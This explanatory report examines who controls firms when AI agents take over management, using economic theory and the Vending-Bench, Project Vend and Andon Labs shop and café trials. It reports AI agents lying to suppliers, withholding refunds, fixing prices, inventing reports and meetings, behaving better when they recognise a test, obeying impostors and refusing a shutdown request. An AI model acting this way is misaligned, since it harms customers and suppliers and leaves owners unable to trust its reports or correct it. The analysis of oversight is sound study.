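# Control of firms and institutions when AI systems take over economic and organisational roles

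## Who controls a firm, and which of its functions an AI can take over

Control of a firm is the power to decide what happens to its money, property and staff. In a typical company, the owners legally hold that power but delegate most of it to a board of directors, which delegates most of it to managers. AI systems now do part of the managers' work. They set prices, screen job applicants, instruct other AI systems and, in a few experiments, run an entire small business. Many are AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account.

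When AI takes over functions in a firm, do the owners still control it, and who is responsible for what it does? Economists developed most of the ideas needed to approach these questions for firms staffed by people. The ideas also apply to AI, though they fail in some interesting ways.

### What managers do, and who can stop them

The work of management comes down to roughly six functions:

- setting goals: what the firm will sell, to whom, and what counts as a good year
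- allocating money among products, sites and suppliers
- hiring, promoting and dismissing staff
- setting prices
- supervising the work
- reporting results to owners, lenders and the authorities

An AI system can take over one of a firm's functions without taking over the others. Airlines, for example, have let software adjust fares for decades without giving it control of the company.

Several parties can check what managers do, each with different powers. Owners can vote out the directors or sell their shares. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and its members have their own duties under company law. Staff can refuse an order, resign, or report it to someone outside the firm. Customers can go elsewhere. Lenders can attach conditions to their loans. Grossman and Hart point out in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that a firm may be unable to sell its own machine without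 the permission of a lender who holds the machine as collateral. Courts can award damages, and regulators can fine a firm or withdraw its licence.

Most of these checks work after the event. A customer leaves once the price has gone up, and a court may hear the case years later. Staff are better placed to stop something before it happens, as is the board for large decisions. Nearly everyone on the list also relies on what the managers report. Handing over the reporting to an AI system that makes the decisions is therefore a bigger step than it looks, because the system then supplies the evidence others use to judge it.

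### What ownership gives the owner

Owners make few of a firm's decisions themselves. Grossman and Hart define owning an asset as holding the residual control rights over it, which are the rights to decide whatever contracts leave open. For example, suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book's prospects improve, and the publisher wants a second run that the contract doesn't cover. The owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

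In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter, but the contract has no clause about it. The mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no good alternative. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could have ordered the switch and dismissed a mine manager who refused. But Hart adds that dismissal is a threat only if somebody else can run the mine, so an indispensable manager keeps her bargaining power even as an employee.

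A firm that runs on AI should worry about depending on the developer of its model, which it usually rents. The firm owns the shop and the stock, but the developer owns the model and decides whatever the service contract leaves open, such as when to change or retire the model and what it will decline to do. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, point out that an owner can dismiss workers one by one, while a party that buys a service can "fire" only the whole firm that supplies it. Similarly, a firm that dislikes one habit of its rented model can rewrite the model's instructions, but if that doesn't work, it must accept the habit or give up the model. Leaving is expensive if all the firm's knowledge of suppliers and customers has built up inside that one system.

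Hart and Moore also show how owning assets gives control over people. In their example, a chef works on a yacht with a skipper and a tycoon, and could learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100 that would be worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the three of them split the 240, so the chef would get only 80 and does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns it, the skipper is replaceable and gets no share, so the chef gets 120 and learns it. People tend to act in the interest of whoever controls their access to the assets they work with. The thesis of *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) is that owners must control people indirectly, through assets, because nobody can buy or sell human capital.

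AI labour does not fit this pattern, because whoever owns a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, owns both the worker and the machine and can copy them. An AI system also has no clear counterpart to the chef's reasons for pleasing the tycoon, since what it does depends on its training and instructions. The owner can't rely on those reasons, but can control the system more directly than a person, provided the training and instructions work as intended.

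### A delegate who knows more than the principal

A delegate is a person or AI system that makes a decision on behalf of another party, the principal. (Economists call the delegate an "agent", but this report uses "delegate" to avoid confusion with AI agents.) The delegate knows more about the work than the principal does, and may pursue slightly different goals.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a theory of who really decides in this situation. Formal authority is the legal right to decide. Effective authority, which they call real authority, is actual control over the decision. In their model the delegate looks into a set of possible projects and recommends one, and the principal can always overrule him. If she has managed to learn about the projects herself, she picks the one she prefers. If she has not, she approves his recommendation, because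 a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. This rubber-stamping is perfectly rational. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the profit from her preferred project, E is the probability that she knows enough to choose, e is the probability that the delegate does, α is the fraction of B she can expect from the delegate's preferred project, and g(E) is what it costs her to reach E.

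The owner's gain from raising E slightly is proportional to (1 − αe)·B, so it shrinks as the delegate gets better at finding projects (higher e) and closer to her in aims (higher α). If B is 100, the figure is 40 with a middling delegate (e = 0.8, α = 0.75) and about 7 with an excellent one (e = 0.98, α = 0.95). In the second case, an owner with other things to do will more or less stop looking for projects herself. Effective authority therefore shifts towards a capable delegate even if nobody intends it.

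In the model, the principal knows α, but the owner of an AI system has to estimate it. An aligned AI, one that tries to do what its principal wants, would have an α close to 1. An owner who believes her AI is aligned has little reason to keep checking it, even though checking is how she would find out that she was wrong.

A principal with too many matters to oversee has less time to learn about each, and Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely she is to rubber-stamp it. They also find that a well-designed firm keeps its principals overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when a principal has no time to interfere. This benefit probably doesn't extend to software, which presumably works without being promised a free hand, but overload still weakens the principal's oversight.

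An owner can also choose when to step in. Under human approval, an AI's decision takes effect only after a person agrees to it. A looser arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, lets the delegate act without asking, but the principal can still stop the project later at a cost. She will then intervene only if the loss is bigger than the cost of stopping the project. Investors use a related device. Hart describes a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of venture capital contracts, many of which give the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. An owner could write a similar trigger for an AI system, so that a person takes over pricing once losses pass a certain figure.

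### Staff as a check

Aghion and Tirole, following the economist Herbert Simon, note that a worker accepts a boss's orders only within an "area of acceptance" and can quit if the orders go beyond it. They argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. A manager who wants to falsify the accounts needs a bookkeeper, who can refuse, resign or call the regulator.

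This check has weaknesses. An employer who can dismiss workers individually has power over a lone objector, and staff have stayed silent during many frauds. Still, the check operates before the harm happens, and it rests with many people who differ in what they will refuse to do.

An AI system that replaces a bookkeeper cannot resign. It may refuse some orders, because developers train their models to refuse certain kinds of request, and it could report wrongdoing if somebody gave it the means and the instruction to do so. But those limits come from the developer or the owner, and they are much the same in every copy. Whereas each clerk has a different area of acceptance, copies of one model share nearly the same one, so a manager who finds a wording that gets past one copy can get past them all. An honest owner also benefits, since one correction reaches every copy. Automation can therefore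 shift control away from the owner, who lacks the time to check, and from the staff to whoever writes the system's instructions.

### Fifty decisions out of ten thousand

Suppose an AI system at an online retailer makes 10,000 decisions a day about prices, refunds, supplier orders and job applicants. One in 2,000 is harmful, which makes five on an average day. The owner reads 50 decisions a day, chosen at random, and recognises every harmful one she reads. Each harmful decision has a 0.5% chance of being read, so on an average day the chance that she catches at least one of the five is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. On average, it takes her about forty days to catch the first one, and by then the system has made about 200 harmful decisions.

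She still has formal authority, since she may reverse any decision, rewrite the instructions or switch the system off. But 9,950 decisions a day take effect without her seeing them, which in Aghion and Tirole's notation puts E at 0.005, and effective authority has moved to the system. Reading more helps only slowly, because she would have to read about 1,300 decisions a day to have an even chance of catching one harmful decision. Approving every decision herself would not solve the problem either, because an eight-hour day leaves her less than three seconds for each.

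She is much more likely to catch a harmful decision if she narrows down which decisions to read. Suppose a filter picks out the 200 largest or most unusual decisions, and these include three of the five harmful ones. If she reads 50 of the 200 at random, she has about a 58% chance of catching at least one harmful decision, for the same effort. Alfred Sloan ran General Motors on a similar principle. Routine details never reached him, and Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs quote him in *Transformative AI and Firms* as saying, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

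The improvement depends on the harm being large or unusual. This filter would miss a refund rule that shortchanges every customer by a few cents, because each refund looks ordinary. And if the AI system itself chooses which decisions count as exceptions, the owner again has to rely on its report.

### How much of this AI agents can do

Older software could take over only work that someone could write out as rules. Chatterji and colleagues argue that AI has removed that limit and, unlike earlier digital technology, may extend to a firm's executive functions. They expect AI to take over tasks with a clear objective first. Pricing and ordering stock fit that description because the profit or loss shows up quickly. Deciding the firm's purpose and judging whether a new manager is any good fit it poorly.

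The best current measurements come from METR, which evaluates AI models. They use the "time horizon" introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* with tasks that would take people far longer, and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful.

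The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons are also based on completing a task half the time, which is a low standard for running a payroll. And software tasks, however long, do not test whether a system can deal with a supplier who lies to it or an employee who stops turning up.

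### Four questions to ask of any case

For any firm or public body that hands decisions to an AI system, four questions bring out where control lies.

- What does the AI decide? The answer should name the functions, since a system that sets prices within a range and a system that chooses the firm's goals have little in common.
- Who can overrule it? This covers both the right to do so and the practical chance, which depends on time, information and what it costs to undo a decision.
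- Who is liable? Accountability requires an identifiable party who must explain a decision and whom someone can sanction for it. Aghion and Tirole cite a legal argument for holding the principal responsible when she has the power to intervene and the delegate cannot pay for the damage, which describes most AI systems. They also note growing support among legal specialists for rules that take account of effective authority, and an owner who reads 50 decisions in 10,000 might find that approach more forgiving.
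- What happens if someone replaces it? If another system or a person could take over within days, the owner's right to dismiss it is worth something. If the business would stop, the AI system, or the company that supplies it, has become Hart's indispensable mine manager.

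## A vending business run by AI models

Since early 2025, researchers have used vending machines, one of the simplest kinds of business, to test whether an AI agent can manage a firm. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. It then worked with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to open a real one called Project Vend in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In both, an AI agent chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers and customers. Nobody can overrule the agent in the simulation, but people kept a few decisions for themselves in the office business.

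### A simulated year of trading

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models stay coherent over a long job. The model only has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is easy, but one run takes more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or slid into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The failures did not coincide with the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filling up, so a shortage of memory probably didn't cause them. An owner would worry more about the failed runs than about the average, because a manager who usually does well but occasionally stops functioning needs constant supervision.

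In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run the business. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storage room to the machine and pays a $2 daily fee for the machine's location. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

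Andon Labs had by then operated real vending machines, and it made the second version harsher to match that experience. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods after a sale. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A variant, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location. The models can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

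The owner keeps only one of the six functions of management, setting goals, and delegates nearly everything else. Under the instructions, the model will get no help and only the final balance counts.

The best score doubled in nine months. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended its year with about $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Inc. reported. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The gap between the top two is smaller than the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs gives for GPT-6 Astra's average, so their order means little.

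The AI models' labour is cheap. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees for a simulated year of $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model that averaged $14,428.

### What the models did to suppliers, customers and rivals

Claude Opus 4.6 earned part of its money dishonestly. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it got a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had actually bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recounts that when a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, the model agreed but didn't pay, on the grounds that "every dollar matters". In its review of the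 year, the model listed avoiding refunds as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 arranged with competing vending machines to sell bottled water at $3, though accounts differ on whether one rival joined or all three. When another machine ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later.

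Price-fixing occurred again in the summer, when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Human cartels tend to collapse in the same way, because each member gains by undercutting the others.

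At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements. It later moved towards similar schemes anyway, proposing that the machines set price floors or divide the products among themselves. In a real market the owner could end up in court over an agreement she had never heard of. (Pricing software in real markets raises the same problem, which a later section takes up.)

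Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the figure up. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied quite methodically. It once multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. The table shows the conduct of six models alongside their earnings.

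| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for; did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes; proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds; did not collude |
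| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds and fixed the price of water |

The most honest model in the table also earned the most, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty, though dishonesty may still help a weaker model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 and fewer cartels than with earlier versions, but also lower earnings.

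The models' conduct also changes unpredictably from one release to the next. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, but Claude Fable 5, released about two weeks later, moved back towards their behaviour. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, only Sol lied. An owner who rents a model therefore has to check its honesty from scratch each time she accepts an upgrade from the developer.

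In Aghion and Tirole's model, α measures how well the delegate's aims match the principal's, which is hard to judge here. If only the bank balance counts, the match seems close to perfect even when the model cheats suppliers. Most real owners also want to stay out of court and keep their suppliers, but the instruction mentioned neither aim.

### Whether simulated suppliers reward empty promises

A language model also plays the suppliers, and it may be easier to bargain down than a real wholesaler. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and a model may accept a confident claim about a competitor's price. A real wholesaler would check the order history before cutting prices by 40% for a customer who promised exclusivity, and would probably want that promise in writing.

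Two of the cases above fit this suspicion. Opus 4.6's false promise of exclusivity got it a discount immediately. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get its supplier down to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. If lies work this well in the test, the score overstates what a dishonest manager could earn, and the test gives models a reason to lie that they might not have in the real world.

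The objection weakens the profit figures more than the findings about conduct. Andon Labs included suppliers who try to exploit the agent, so not all of them give in easily. Bluffing about a rival's quote also works on people, at least the first time. A model that multiplies real prices by 0.79 and presents them as a previous supplier's shows that it will fabricate quotes to get a discount, however the supplier replies.

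A newer difficulty is that models can recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the original paper during its run, including that every product has a reference price and a price elasticity. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions, 新智元 reports. It placed only small orders, paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

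Recognising a test can also improve a model's behaviour while the test lasts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, but it suggests that an owner can't rely on a model's clean record in simulation when deciding whether to let it manage a business.

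Andon Labs has since moved part of its testing out of simulation. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. In early results, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503, and a service called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop under the nickname Claudius for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, the model was told that it owned the machine, though it did not, and that it should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers,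 who were Anthropic employees, over the messaging service Slack. Its email tool could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs staff acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

Claudius was good at finding things, and quickly located two suppliers when asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It also refused requests for dangerous goods. But it was bad at making money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them, and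 sold them for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly every customer was staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic blames much of this on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which left it too willing to do whatever a customer asked. The model also lacked proper business tools and had trouble remembering what it had learned. None of this involves the conflict of interest that economists worry about in human managers. Claudius got nothing for the stock it gave away, whereas a human manager who does this usually gets something in return.

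On 31 March, Claudius reported discussing restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes an invented meeting with the team, in which its behaviour was explained as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

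Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, describes an agent that invented a named four-person pricing team when a customer asked who made sure that prices were fair. Another agent reported a monthly safety inspection that had never taken place, including findings and a date for the next visit. Andon Labs found that practically all such fabrications served to please whoever was asking. An owner who relies on the manager's reports and asks for reassurance may therefore well get it, whether or not it is justified.

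### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs then rebuilt the business piece by piece. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius a customer database to track orders and deliveries, and a stock system that always showed what it had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. They also gave it a web browser for comparing suppliers and a way to collect payment before ordering.

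They also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. In the first phase, it had answered with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Prices and waiting times went up, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic remarks that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, and counts this procedure among the most effective changes.

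A second agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. It even made money on some of the tungsten cubes, using a laser engraving machine that Andon Labs had bought.

Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because Anthropic introduced them over the same months without clearly separating the phases. Many employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals, which would have improved the accounts under any manager.

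### An AI chief executive

Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, to put it under more pressure to perform. This change was the least successful, but also the most instructive. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel. Cash also required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision.

Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the shop gave up all the revenue. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite its chief executive.

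The problem was that the AI chief executive had much the same judgement as the agents under it, not that they disobeyed it. In a deployment with the same structure, Andon Labs watched two operations agents work under an AI chief executive for months and never saw either try to overrule or sidestep it.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which probably made Cash worse at catching Claudius's mistakes. Suppose that 100 customers ask for a favour, and the shopkeeper wrongly wants to grant ten of the requests. A supervisor that misses a fifth of bad requests at random would let two of the ten through. But the wording of these ten has already persuaded the shopkeeper, and a supervisor running on the same model will probably find it persuasive too, so it might let nine through. Its error rate on ordinary requests could still look fine, but what matters is how often it catches the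 requests that fooled the shopkeeper.

An engineer asked Claudius to agree on a price now for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour Cash praised the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. The US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans this kind of contract. Neither agent noticed, and the deal was about to go ahead when a staff member told them about the law. If it had gone through, someone at Anthropic or Andon Labs would presumably have had to answer for it, since an AI agent can't be fined.

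The two agents also distracted each other from their work. Overnight, they sometimes stopped discussing sales and wrote to each other at length about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with firmer instructions. Similarly, Andon Labs found that the agents running its own machines consistently wrote wordier and more grandiose messages to each other than to customers. When Andon Labs staff were slow to deal with some refunds, one AI chief executive wrote repeatedly in its notes about a "nuclear" payment crisis.

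An owner could try a supervisor model from a different developer, which should help with errors peculiar to one model. It would help less with the main weakness here, excessive eagerness to please, because Andon Labs had used six different language models by August 2025 and found this weakness in all of its agents.

Procedures probably helped more than the chief executive because they rely less on judgement. A customer can persuade a model that a price is fair, and can persuade a second copy too, but can't change what the supplier charges by sending messages on Slack. Once Claudius had to look up the cost before quoting a price, it based each quote partly on a fact from outside the conversation. But someone has to foresee a problem to write a procedure for it, and a checklist would probably not have covered onion futures.

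### How the shopkeeper declared a new chief executive

The staff held a vote to name the chief executive, later called Seymour Cash. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee then told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The same person proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius then seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir had been elected head of the business.

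The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the position to Seymour Cash, as they had planned. They could do so because they ran the software and wrote the agents' instructions. Claudius had no formal authority to appoint anybody, and the operators could reverse anything its announcement changed. In a larger firm, other AI agents might have begun taking orders from Claudius's appointee before anyone noticed.

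Claudius could not reliably tell who its principal was, though economic models of delegation generally assume that a delegate knows this. It could identify people only by what they typed, and anyone could type that they spoke for a department. At another Andon Labs machine, pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Another agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. These failures are separate from bad aims or poor business sense, because even a perfectly loyal agent is dangerous if a stranger can become its principal just by claiming to be.

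Later agents may be harder to fool. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial that Fortune's journalists ran before a conference in June 2026. One editor sent an Andon Labs agent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues, and the agent rejected it. The agent also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. That refusal is reasonable if the staff member had no right to ask, but an operator would want to be certain that the agent could tell who had that right.

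### Which decisions needed a person

The AI could not spend money on its own at any stage. In the first phase, every order went to Andon Labs staff, who secretly acted as the wholesaler. In the second, Anthropic deliberately did not give Claudius access to a payment interface, so a person had to make each purchase. Andon Labs applied the same rule across its machines, which prevented anyone from receiving a MacBook for $5.

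People also controlled some other steps. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand. After a customer misled one agent with an imaginary budget of $1 million, the agent wrote an email offering to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but a human reviewer stopped the email. When Claudius heard about shoplifters, it tried to recruit a member of staff as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the plan after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ people.

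Claudius needed human approval to spend money, but not to choose the stock, set prices, grant discounts or make promises to customers, and most of the losses came from those decisions. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. A rule about purchases does not prevent this kind of lost revenue, since the agent hadn't bought anything. An owner who wants to limit losses would need a second rule for discounts, credits and refunds above a certain size, and it would have to bind an AI chief executive as well.

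The operators easily replaced the manager, changing the model twice while the shop stayed open. They could do this partly because the customer records, stock costs and notes were stored in tools outside the model, where a successor could read them. As a result, no version of Claudius became as indispensable as Hart's mine manager.

Lichtenberg describes the original premise as a business that an AI runs with "no human input", but Anthropic says people bought the goods, stocked the shelves and stepped in when the agents had trouble with customers. Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg a year on that he doubted humans could run the machine much better, though he conceded that the agents get overwhelmed when many people ask for things at once. In the Fortune trial, about 25 journalists placed requests, and the agent lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made,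 and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. Andon Labs has still expanded to a shop and a café, where the AI manages human staff.

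## A shop and a café where an AI manages human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses in which an AI agent manages human employees. Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Both agents choose their staff and tell them what to do, whereas Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, had no authority to employ anyone. A bad decision by Luna or Mona can therefore put an employee out of work as well as lose the owner money.

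### What the two agents decide

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop, gave the AI manager, Luna, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It works through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras, which also let it watch its employees. The shop sells books, candles and tungsten cubes, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*.

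Mona, the café's AI manager, runs on Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Andon Labs again signed the lease and handed it over to the AI with some starting capital. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, screened the applications, held interviews by phone and made the offers. The baristas make and serve the coffee. Customers can order from them or from Mona, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*

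Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Luna asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or when unsure about strategy. But a reporter from the local news site SFGate thought people had to rubber-stamp every decision, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

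Luna's description of its own independence is weak evidence, because earlier Andon Labs agents made up a pricing team and a safety inspection. The excess stock reported in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) makes the description more believable, since a person who seriously reviewed each order would probably have stepped in.

### Why both lose money

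Neither business was profitable in September 2026. The shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200 when Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reported on it, and was $60,000 in September, according to SFGate. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By early May its sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of its starting budget was left.

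Petersson blamed the shop's losses on Luna's leniency as a manager, while SFGate pointed to the fees for running the AI model, which far exceeded the shop's revenue. Andon Labs has also named high rent and the cost of human staff, according to a Japanese summary of one of its posts (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*).

A rough calculation supports the last explanation. The rent is $7,500 a month, and two full-time employees on San Francisco's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would cost roughly $6,600 a month more. Over five months, rent and wages would total about $70,000, before any spending on stock. The balance fell by only $40,000, so either sales covered the difference or Andon Labs pays some of the costs from another account. If it does use another account, the real loss is larger than the published one.

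A human manager with the same lease might also have lost money, so the losses don't show that an AI is a worse shopkeeper than a person. When one clerk spoke to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* about an hour into his shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything. Andon Labs expects both businesses to become profitable eventually, because the agents have improved with each new model.

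### Employees who know more than their manager

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, effective authority tends to move to whoever has the information. Luna and Mona know more than Andon Labs about the daily running of their businesses, but their employees know more than they do about what is physically in the shop and the café.

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". These details come from Andon Labs' own post, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

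Luna has similar trouble in San Francisco. It keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that it's "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He still calls Luna a decent manager and likes its flexibility when employees need time off.

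His refusals fit Simon's idea that a worker follows orders only within an "area of acceptance". He risks little by refusing, because Luna depends on cameras and the staff themselves to find out whether a job has been done. His judgement benefits the owner by protecting the shop from some of Luna's mistakes, but it also means that a person on a clerk's pay still does part of the managing.

Luna has firmer control over work that passes through its software. The clerk can ignore a request to pick up a coaster, but he can't sell items himself because he has no permission to use the payment system. When the SFGate reporter wanted to buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda, the reporter had to order from Luna by telephone, even though the clerk was at the counter. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

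### Job applicants and city officials

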